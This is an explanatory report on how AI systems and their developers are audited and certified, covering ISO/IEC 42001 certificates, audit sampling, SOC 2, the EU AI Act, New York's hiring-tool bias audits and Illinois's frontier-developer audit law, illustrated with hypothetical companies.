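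The certification firm may not advise the same client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits under any name. These rules address one source of bias, but the client still pays for its certification, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 itself describes as a potential threat to impartiality.

Before the audit, the firm must ask whether the client will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code or raw data. It then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If not, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. Otherwise, the audit goes ahead. The items that ISO/IEC 42006 adds to the certificate don't include a list of what the client withheld.

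The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it doesn't authorise the company to label products, processes or services.

### One scope statement, phrase by phrase

ServiceNow, an American company that sells software for running business processes, states the scope of its certification in a footnote to a web article. The footnote is one long sentence that contains most of what a buyer needs to know.

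| Phrase | What it settles | What a buyer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certification" | The standard and its edition | Who issued the certificate, and when it expires |
| "limited to the Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)" | The auditors assessed how ServiceNow manages AI | How well any of its products works |
| "supporting ServiceNow AI, including the agents, tools, and utilities" | The AI features sold under this name are in scope | Whether a particular feature is one of them |
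| "internally developed and third-party AI models" | ServiceNow's handling of both kinds of model is in scope | How the outside developers train and test theirs |
| "across platform and business unit features" | The scope extends beyond a single product | Which business units have such features |
| "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider" | ServiceNow is in scope as a maker and seller of AI | How ServiceNow uses AI on its own staff, and how customers use what they buy |
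| "statement of applicability, version 1.0, dated Aug. 22, 2025" | One particular list of controls applies | Which controls ServiceNow excluded, and why |

The third phrase is the hardest to apply because "including" introduces examples, none of which is a named product. A feature that ServiceNow launched last month may well fall within the scope, but a customer would have to ask. In 2024, AWS instead named four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A buyer can check that list quickly, but AWS has to extend it to cover another service.

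The last phrase is the most useful to a buyer because it identifies the document to request, the statement of applicability. Without it, nobody outside ServiceNow can tell whether the auditors checked all 38 controls or a smaller set. The date also lets a buyer notice if the company later issues a new version.

Announcements often contain less information than certificates. Anthropic (2025) described its certification as "independent validation" that it had implemented a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It named the certifier, Schellman Compliance, and the body that accredits Schellman, so readers can look into the certifier. The announcement does not state the certificate's scope, but refers readers to the certificate on the company's website. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard in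 general terms and also omits the scope. Readers therefore have to open the certificate to learn which of Anthropic's activities and products the auditors considered.

### Systems, criteria and dates

Any check has five boundaries: which organisation and systems it covers, which criteria apply, what period it concerns, what evidence the checker examined, and how much confidence the result deserves. A company can publish an accurate certificate and still leave readers with a false belief about any of these.

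Pellworth puts "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" at the foot of every page of its website, including the page that sells its video-interview tool. The company is certified, but no auditor has looked at how it manages that tool. A buyer could wrongly assume that the certificate covers the tool, and could make the same mistake about a certified company's subsidiary or about an outside model that the company builds into its product.

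The criteria can also mislead less visibly, because the company sets so many of them. The standard defines *effectiveness* as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. If Pellworth plans for 75% agreement with past hiring decisions and reaches 78%, its system is effective in this sense. A rival that aims for 90% and reaches 85% has a shortfall to explain to its auditors. Both companies may hold the same certificate, and a buyer who sees only the certificates can't tell which company set the higher target.

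The date of an audit matters more for AI than for most of what management-system auditors examine. In March, two months after receiving its certificate, Pellworth starts using another company's language model to read CVs. Its statement of applicability still excludes the control on suppliers because Pellworth "buys no AI components", which is no longer true. Under the standard, Pellworth should reassess its risks when it proposes such a change, and a conscientious company would revise the statement and tell its certifier. If Pellworth does neither, the certifier may not find out until the next visit, which could be nine or ten months away. Pellworth releases a new version of the tool every couple of months, so it could release four or five before then.

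The certificate stays valid throughout, but the hospital group can't treat it as evidence about the language model, which arrived after the auditors left.

Accountants mark the period more clearly. American buyers of cloud software often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which always cover security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

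A *Type I* report contains the accountants' opinion, as of a single date, on whether the company describes its system fairly and whether its controls are *suitably designed*, meaning that they would meet the company's commitments if people operated them as described. A *Type II* report adds an opinion on whether the controls *operated effectively* throughout a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the accountants' tests and their results.

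Suppose Pellworth introduces a rule on 20 June that a senior engineer must approve every release. In a Type I report dated 30 June, the accountants can truthfully conclude that this control is suitably designed, even though no release has yet gone through it. For a Type II report covering July to December, they would check a sample of the releases from those months for approvals. If two approvals were missing, they would list them as exceptions in the report, where the hospital group could read about them. A vendor that advertises "SOC 2" without naming the type may have had its controls examined on one day.

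An ISO/IEC 42001 audit falls between the two. Stage 2 goes beyond design, because the auditors look for evidence that people have carried out the procedures. But the certificate doesn't include an opinion on a defined past period, and most buyers never see the audit report.

### What a sample can miss

Auditors can't read everything, so they sample. According to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, an audit therefore doesn't guarantee complete conformity. Every audit report has to carry a disclaimer to the same effect. Simple arithmetic can show roughly how large the problem is, which the disclaimer doesn't indicate.

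Imagine that Pellworth keeps several thousand records of applicants' complaints and that 5% of them are faulty, perhaps because nobody replied. An auditor draws 30 at random. Each has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 30 are sound is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

About one audit in five would therefore find nothing wrong. The table gives the same chance for other fault rates and sample sizes.

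| Share of records that are faulty | Sample of 10 finds none | Sample of 30 finds none | Sample of 60 finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | Almost never |

Sampling works well for finding widespread neglect but often misses rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty record, the auditor needs to sample 59 records if the fault rate is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%. If 30 sampled records contain no faults, the auditor can rule out a fault rate above roughly 10% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out a rate of 5%.

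When there are few records, an auditor has to read a large share of them to have a good chance of noticing a gap. Pellworth's certifier looked at the score comparisons for four of the last ten releases. If one of the ten comparisons was missing, the certifier had a 60% chance of overlooking it. If two were missing, the chance of overlooking both was one in three.

Repeated visits make a persistent fault easier to catch. If the same 5% fault persists and the auditor draws 30 new complaint records at the first audit and at each of two surveillance visits, the chance of missing it all three times falls to about 1%. This requires the auditor to check the same kind of record each time, but surveillance visits need not cover everything.

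All these figures depend on the records being drawn at random and the auditor recognising any fault in them. If Pellworth's compliance manager picks the 30 records, a clean result means very little. An experienced auditor may find more faults than a random draw would by going straight to the awkward cases, such as the release that went out in August while the usual engineer was on holiday. But the auditor can't use a sample picked by judgement to estimate the fault rate in the whole archive, so an auditor who wants to target awkward cases and estimate that rate has to draw two samples.

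### How sure the checker is

Two checkers can apply the same criteria to the same company over the same period and still offer different degrees of confidence. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for accountants who give opinions on things other than financial statements, an engagement provides either *reasonable* or *limited* assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives the opinion that, in all material respects, Pellworth compared scores before its releases. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and concludes only that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest that Pellworth had failed to compare scores.

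The wording differs because reasonable assurance takes more work than limited assurance. For a limited engagement, an accountant might interview the head of engineering, read a summary of the year's releases and follow up anything odd. For a reasonable one, the accountant would probably also pick individual releases, obtain the original score files and redo some of the comparisons. Neither level has a fixed percentage, and even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because records can be forged and samples can miss problems. Both types of SOC 2 report give reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of levels for leading AI developers.

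A vendor can exploit the difference between the two levels of assurance without lying, because "independently assured" is true of both. "Nothing came to our attention" can be a weak endorsement if the accountant had little opportunity to notice anything, but readers who don't know the vocabulary may take it for a strong one.

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have no such grading. The certifier decides whether it has enough evidence of conformity and either issues the certificate or refuses it. ISO/IEC 42006 contains other measures meant to keep the amount of audit work consistent, including an annex on how to calculate the length of an audit. A buyer who wants to know how thoroughly the auditors checked can ask Pellworth for the audit report, which must include the audit's scope, its dates and a summary of the evidence.

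### Uptake and the case for the standard

No reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is available. Such numbers usually come from the yearly ISO Survey, which counts certificates from accredited certifiers, as IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) explains. Since October 2025, IAF CertSearch (2025), an online database of accredited certificates, has offered the survey's figures up to 2024 and charts of daily certification activity, so it may yet provide a count.

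A total number of certificates would be hard to interpret anyway, since one can cover a global company and another a single team. For now, most statements about growth come from firms that sell certification. BSI (2026), for example, reported rapidly growing demand when it announced in March that a third accreditation body had approved it to certify AI management systems.

Certifiers argue that buyers need a way to tell serious auditors from the rest. In BSI (2025), the company's digital director warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers whose assessments could differ radically. BSI reported that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that AI developers provide many of these services, which raises doubts about independence. BSI's survey of 8,911 working people in eight countries found that 63% of senior leaders would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated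 them.

BSI has an interest in this argument, since it publishes the standards and sells certification, but its warning is plausible. Before ISO/IEC 42006, there was no international standard specific to certifiers of AI management systems, and its rules on competence and consultancy are concrete enough for an accreditation body to enforce. The survey result supports a narrower claim, that outside validation would make leaders more trusting. This is good for buyers only if the validated tools deserve more trust. The survey was also about validating tools, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't do.

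Kuch and Kirmes go further, arguing that a company with a good management system can control the conditions in which it uses a complex model, even where nobody can reliably predict or directly test how the model will behave. The company can limit the model's inputs, monitor its outputs and restrict the damage when it goes wrong. They therefore call certified management systems "the only trust anchor available" for complex systems.

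The first part of the argument is persuasive. If Pellworth's new language model begins to misread foreign qualifications, applicants will be better off if someone at the company is watching the scores, has the authority to withdraw the release and knows how to reach the customers. An auditor can check that such a person exists. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires more than orderly records, because certification is supposed to demonstrate that the management system can consistently achieve the company's stated policy and objectives.

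"Only" goes too far, because a buyer can measure a model's results without understanding the model or predicting its behavior. The senior nurses who judge 400 past applications don't need to know anything about neural networks. But they can't tell from those applications who at Pellworth would notice if next month's version did worse. The certifier's visit can help answer that kind of question.

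## Checks on single AI systems: European product rules and New York's hiring-tool audits

A management-system certificate shows how Pellworth runs its AI work, while two laws concern the tool itself, which is what the hospital group is buying. The European Union's AI Act lists requirements that a system such as Pellworth's will have to meet before the company can sell it. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has compared how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

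If Pellworth sells in both places, it will check its own compliance with a long list of criteria in Europe. In New York, an outside auditor will measure the tool, but the law doesn't require the tool to reach any particular result.

### Who does the checking under the AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already has its own European safety law, such as a lift or a medical device, or because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

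The *provider* is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Articles 9 to 15 set the main requirements for the system, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Some providers need a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessment under EU product law. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 43*, and the last row reflects the text as amended in 2026.

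| Kind of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and the other uses in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems (area 1), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, if those standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions |
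| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires |

Pellworth's tool belongs in the top row. The company could pay a certifier for a voluntary opinion, but the Act's procedure for hiring tools does not involve a notified body.

EU legislators explained in the Act's preamble that professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but that other AI systems posed different kinds of risk. Providers of those systems should therefore generally do the assessment themselves, at least in an initial phase. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess hiring tools, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

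### How Pellworth assesses itself

The self-assessment procedure is called *internal control*. Pellworth first checks that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act, which covers areas including testing procedures, data management and reporting serious incidents. It then reviews its technical documentation to determine whether the tool meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. According to INNOQ's *Annex VI*, a copy of the legal text, the provider declares "on its sole responsibility" that the system complies.

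In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a first-party check that ends in a declaration. Pellworth then puts the CE mark on the tool, as it would if a notified body had taken part. A notified body's identification number has to follow the mark, so buyers can tell from a missing number that the provider did the assessment alone.

The requirements give Pellworth a lot of discretion. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires the provider to state its accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions, but it doesn't set a minimum. Pellworth could declare its existing pass mark of 75% agreement with past hiring decisions. An authority that objected would have to argue that this level isn't appropriate for a tool that ranks nurses.

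The Act's requirements on bias are broader than the recruitment association's criteria. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law, and take measures against them. In employment, prohibited discrimination includes discrimination by age and disability. To test for these biases, Pellworth may need to know applicants' ethnicity or disabilities, which privacy law strictly protects.

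A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough. The provider must delete the data afterwards and may not let other parties see them. Restricting access protects applicants, but it may also make it harder for an outside auditor to repeat Pellworth's test.

Public authorities can demand Pellworth's documentation after the tool is on sale, and can fine the company. But a customer can't assume that anyone outside the company has examined its work.

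### What a notified body examines

Corvane, an invented company, sells a system that compares faces at stadium entrances with a list of banned fans. This is remote biometric identification, so Corvane will need a notified body unless it can apply harmonised standards in full. Annex VII of the Act describes the notified body's work and is included in the law firm Osborne Clarke's (2026) marked-up copy of the amended law.

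The notified body assesses Corvane's quality management system and returns for periodic audits. It also examines the technical documentation for the particular system, with full access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs them. It can demand further evidence or tests. If Corvane's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of verifying compliance have proved insufficient.

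If Corvane passes, it receives a certificate valid for up to four years. If it fails because of its training data, it has to retrain the system before applying again.

Such an assessment can therefore include independent performance tests, but it doesn't have to. If Corvane reports thorough tests with good results, the notified body may accept them without running the system. The certificate would then depend partly on Corvane's honesty and on the examiners' ability to recognise a bad test from its description.

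AI in regulated products is instead assessed under the law for each type of product. A medical device, for example, goes through the procedure in medical device law, and the assessor also checks the AI requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid third-party assessment if they apply harmonised standards. Manufacturers of high-risk AI products can do this only if they also apply standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements.

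Legislators removed machinery from this group in 2026, so most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

"Appropriate accuracy" is hard to check against, so EU law relies on standards organisations to fill in the detail. A *harmonised standard* is one that a recognised European standards organisation develops at the Commission's request. According to the Commission's account, published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission reviews the finished standard and, if the assessment is positive, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

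A system that conforms to the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can show that it doesn't. Providers may use other methods, but they have to demonstrate that those methods satisfy the law.

In its request for the AI standards, the European Commission limits the presumption of conformity to those requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that a standard, or part of one, covers. A standard on automatic logs could settle whether Pellworth keeps adequate logs, but it would not help Pellworth defend its accuracy figure.

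The people who write these standards have considerable influence over what the law requires in practice, which is one reason to care who takes part and whether outsiders can follow the work. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

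The standards are also late. The standards organisations missed a first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The first standard came out in July 2026. It covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. It was published as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The other standards were still in development that month.

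Pellworth can therefore follow a harmonised standard when it organises its work, but there is none yet for the tool's accuracy or the quality of its data. Pellworth assesses the tool itself with or without those standards. If the rules applied today, the lack of those standards would require Corvane to use a notified body.

### New versions

The Act requires a new assessment only after a *substantial modification*. This is a change made after the system went on sale that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

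If Pellworth made an unplanned switch from its own model to another company's language model, the change would probably count, because it could affect accuracy, robustness and bias. If it began selling the tool as a way to decide which employees to promote, it would have changed the intended purpose, even if the software stayed the same.

For systems that keep learning after sale, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined the change and its effect on performance in advance and described them in the original documentation. Pellworth could use this rule for a tool that learns from each month's new CVs, if it had set out in that documentation how the tool would learn and how much its results could change.

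This handles changing software better than a certificate for version 4.2 alone. But Pellworth writes the plan and is also the first to decide whether a release fits it. Companies that describe their future changes broadly may have to reassess their systems less often than those that describe them precisely.

### The dates now in force and the supply of notified bodies

The rules for hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation, has reproduced the official text, which contains these dates:

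| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin to apply to the high-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market |

Other systems already on the market will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A hiring tool that went on sale in 2025 and stayed the same could remain exempt indefinitely. Pellworth will find it difficult to stay exempt because it changes its tool so often.

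There seems to be no official count of the notified bodies designated under the AI Act. The preamble to the final text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the unexpectedly heavy burden on companies partly to late standards and partly to delays in setting up conformity assessment at national level. Bodies that already assess products under other EU laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

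Even a large total could leave gaps, because each designation covers only certain types of system. The official list of types includes regulated products, three kinds of biometric system and technologies such as text processing, but it has no entry for hiring as a use. If the Commission decided to require outside assessment for tools like Pellworth's, somebody would first have to find or train qualified assessors.

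### What New York asks an auditor to measure

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is much narrower, and the city has been enforcing it since July 2023. It covers *automated employment decision tools*, meaning tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring or promotion.

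New York City makes the employer responsible for compliance. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. A vendor such as Pellworth can commission the audit for its customers, but those employers remain responsible for complying. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the vendor or employer. The law doesn't require the auditor to be accredited.

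The audit's main result is the *impact ratio*. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects, then divides by the share for the most selected group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at a New York hospital, and that a tool puts forward 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is

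0.20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.67.

Women were two-thirds as likely as men to go forward. The figure for men, the most selected group, is 1.00 by definition.

The auditor does the same for categories of race and ethnicity, and for combinations of sex and ethnicity. The combinations can show disparities that don't appear in the separate figures. For example, a tool might assess equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and select 30% of white men and Black women but only 20% of white women and Black men. Men and women would have the same overall selection rate, as would Black and white applicants, so the ratios for sex and for race would all be 1.00. In the combined categories, the groups selected at 20% would have a ratio of 0.67 to those selected at 30%.

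Pellworth's tool gives scores, and the city's rules use a different rate for scoring tools. The auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates what share of each group scored above it. This works badly for a hospital that reads only the top of the list. In the example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 500 of each might score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1.00, yet the top quarter could consist of 300 men and 200 women. If the tool put that top quarter forward itself instead of giving scores, the same ranking would produce a ratio of 0.67.

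Missing data can also make the ratios misleading. Many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios but reports how many there were. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.96, which is close to parity. It also selects 25 of the 500 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 500 were women, the true ratio would be about 0.71. That is an extreme case, but the published ratio would still be 0.96, so a reader also has to check how many applicants were left out.

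Small groups make the ratio unstable. If the highest selection rate is 25% and a group has only 20 members, the ratio is 1.00 when the tool selects five of them, 0.80 when it selects four and 0.60 when it selects three. The rules let an auditor leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some meaningless figures but also excludes the smallest minorities from the comparison.

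### A measurement without a pass mark

American employment specialists often use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, with a lower ratio suggesting that a selection method may be putting a group at a disadvantage. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this threshold or any other. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says in its FAQ that the law requires no specific action in response to the results. This law would therefore allow the New York hospital to publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool.

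Publication may still have some effect. Discrimination law applies regardless of the audit, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a bad ratio against the employer. An employer that expects this has a reason to fix the tool before the audit or buy another one, but also a reason to conclude that the audit law doesn't apply to it.

The audit leaves out most of what the hospital needs to know about the tool. The required calculation doesn't measure accuracy. A program that ranked applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1.00 in any large group, because a lottery doesn't favor any group, but it would be useless for finding good nurses. The calculation also omits age and disability, so a tool could reject every applicant over fifty without affecting the published figures. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues prefer the term "disparate impact audit" to the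 law's "bias audit" because the calculation covers only one kind of bias, and only for race and gender.

In Illinois, amendments to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibit discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). Unlike New York's law, the amendments don't require employers to have anyone measure discrimination.

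### How many employers complied

Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices that a job applicant in New York should be able to find. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice about their use of a hiring tool.

The study doesn't show that more than nine in ten employers were breaking the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that theirs falls outside the definition. Under the city's rules, a score "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. A hospital whose recruiters mostly read from the top of Pellworth's list could argue that the scores don't meet this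 test because the recruiters make the decisions.

Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs a score, so when an employer publishes no audit, they can't tell whether it is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. It also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools may treat these groups fairly evenly, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools or decided that they were out of scope. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

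In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Among 32 companies, the city department had found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law, because the instances are only potential violations and one company can account for several. Still, the gap suggests that the department's reviews missed a lot.

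DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the compliance reviews. The state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and about three-quarters never reached the department. This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on complaints, especially as applicants may not know that a tool scored them.

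The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department committed to adopting most of them. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### One faulty version under two laws

Once the European rules apply, Pellworth will have to treat the nine-point gap between men and women in version 4.3 as a possible source of unlawful discrimination and take measures against it. But if its engineers persuade themselves that the gap is harmless, they can sign the declaration and sell the tool without having an outsider check the figure. In New York, an auditor would measure the tool's results and the hospital would have to publish them, but the hospital could then keep using version 4.3 without breaking Local Law 144.

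European and New York legislators could borrow from each other's laws. Europe could require an independent measurement of hiring tools before sale, and New York could set a minimum impact ratio. However, a vendor can raise that ratio by making a tool worse at distinguishing between candidates, to the point of picking them at random. If New York wanted employers to use tools that work as well as being fair, it would also have to require a measurement of accuracy.

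## Audits of frontier developers under Illinois and California law

In March, Pellworth started using another company's language model to read CVs. If the model's developer is one of the largest AI developers, Illinois will require that developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. California will designate and register AI auditors but doesn't require developers to use one.

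The Illinois audit concerns a developer's plans for preventing catastrophes, while California's laws concern the controls a company needs to comply with other state laws. Neither state asks an auditor to check whether the model reads CVs correctly.

### Which companies Illinois covers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

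Only large frontier developers need an audit. A start-up that used investors' money to train a model as powerful as theirs, but earned only $100 million, would have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. It wouldn't need a safety framework or an auditor. Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, but the revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of an audit.

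The Act is about *catastrophic risk*, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Unfair treatment of millions of job applicants by a model would not meet this definition.

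The Illinois Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The House did not amend it, and the engrossed bill that the Illinois General Assembly published after the Senate vote has the same audit provisions as the final Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York already had similar transparency and safety rules, but Illinois is the first state to require an audit.

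The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The duty to have an audit begins on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

### The developer writes the framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a *frontier AI framework*. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the company takes when a model reaches them, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using its models internally. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or specify the measures.

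Brackwell, a hypothetical frontier developer, states in its framework that outside experts will examine a model before release if it correctly answers more than 60% of the questions in an internal biology test. A new model scores 57%, so Brackwell releases it without consulting the experts. An auditor can confirm that Brackwell ran the test, recorded the score and followed its own rule. The Act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether 60% is a sensible threshold or whether the test is any good.

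Suppose the next model scores 63%, and Brackwell raises its threshold to 70%, releases the model, and publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days, as the Act requires for any material change. Brackwell may well have complied, because the Act has no waiting period between changing a framework and relying on the change. The public would at least learn that Brackwell had raised the threshold, and could judge the timing.

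This makes the Illinois audit a compliance review in Homewood and colleagues' sense. The framework must cover how the company reviews the adequacy of its safety measures before deciding to release a model or use it extensively internally. But the company does that review itself, and the auditor checks whether it took place as the framework describes.

The section of the Act that the auditor has to check also bans large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor can therefore compare what the company tells the public with what it knows. If Brackwell announces that its model gives no useful help to weapon makers, while its own test results suggest otherwise, an auditor who has read both should report the discrepancy. If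 Brackwell never tested for a risk, the auditor may have nothing to compare its public statements with.

Developers also have a reason to promise less, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. A lawyer at Brackwell might therefore prefer "we will consider consulting outside experts" to a firm rule at 60%. An auditor would find it easier to confirm compliance with the vaguer sentence, but it would protect the public less.

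### What the auditor sees and reports

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention access to the model itself. An auditor who wanted to rerun Brackwell's biology test would have to argue that this was necessary for checking compliance.

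The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

The auditor's report has to contain:

- whether the developer has *substantially* complied with the requirements
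- any material deviations, with an explanation and any recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority
- the names of the people who did the audit, and how the auditor manages conflicts of interest
- the method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature.

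The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material". If Brackwell skipped one of forty required tests, an auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance and might not mention the missing test, though another auditor might consider it the most important of the forty. The Act also doesn't specify reasonable or limited assurance, the two levels that accountants use, so two signed reports could rest on very different amounts of work. Readers will need the description of the method to see how much work each auditor did.

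The assessment of internal controls may be more useful than the verdict on compliance. An auditor who finds that Brackwell's head of safety can't delay a release has to consider that when assessing the controls, even if Brackwell has kept every promise in its framework. But a developer with good controls can still release an unsafe model, and no item on the list requires the auditor to conclude that a model is safe.

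The Act requires the audit to cover only the requirements "of this Section", which is the section on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations. The duty to report serious incidents to the state and the protections for whistleblowers are outside that section. An auditor might still look at incident reporting if the company's framework covers it, but doesn't have to check whether the company met the legal deadline.

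### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and a developer can release new models in the meantime.

The developer decides what to redact, and may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact that version on the same grounds. The ordinary procedure therefore doesn't guarantee officials an unredacted report, though legislators evidently expected that they might sometimes obtain one, since the Act exempts any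 unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests.

Because the audit report is public, a buyer of Brackwell's model will learn more from it than most buyers learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If Brackwell redacts the pages on material deviations, though, the buyer will see that text is missing but not what it said.

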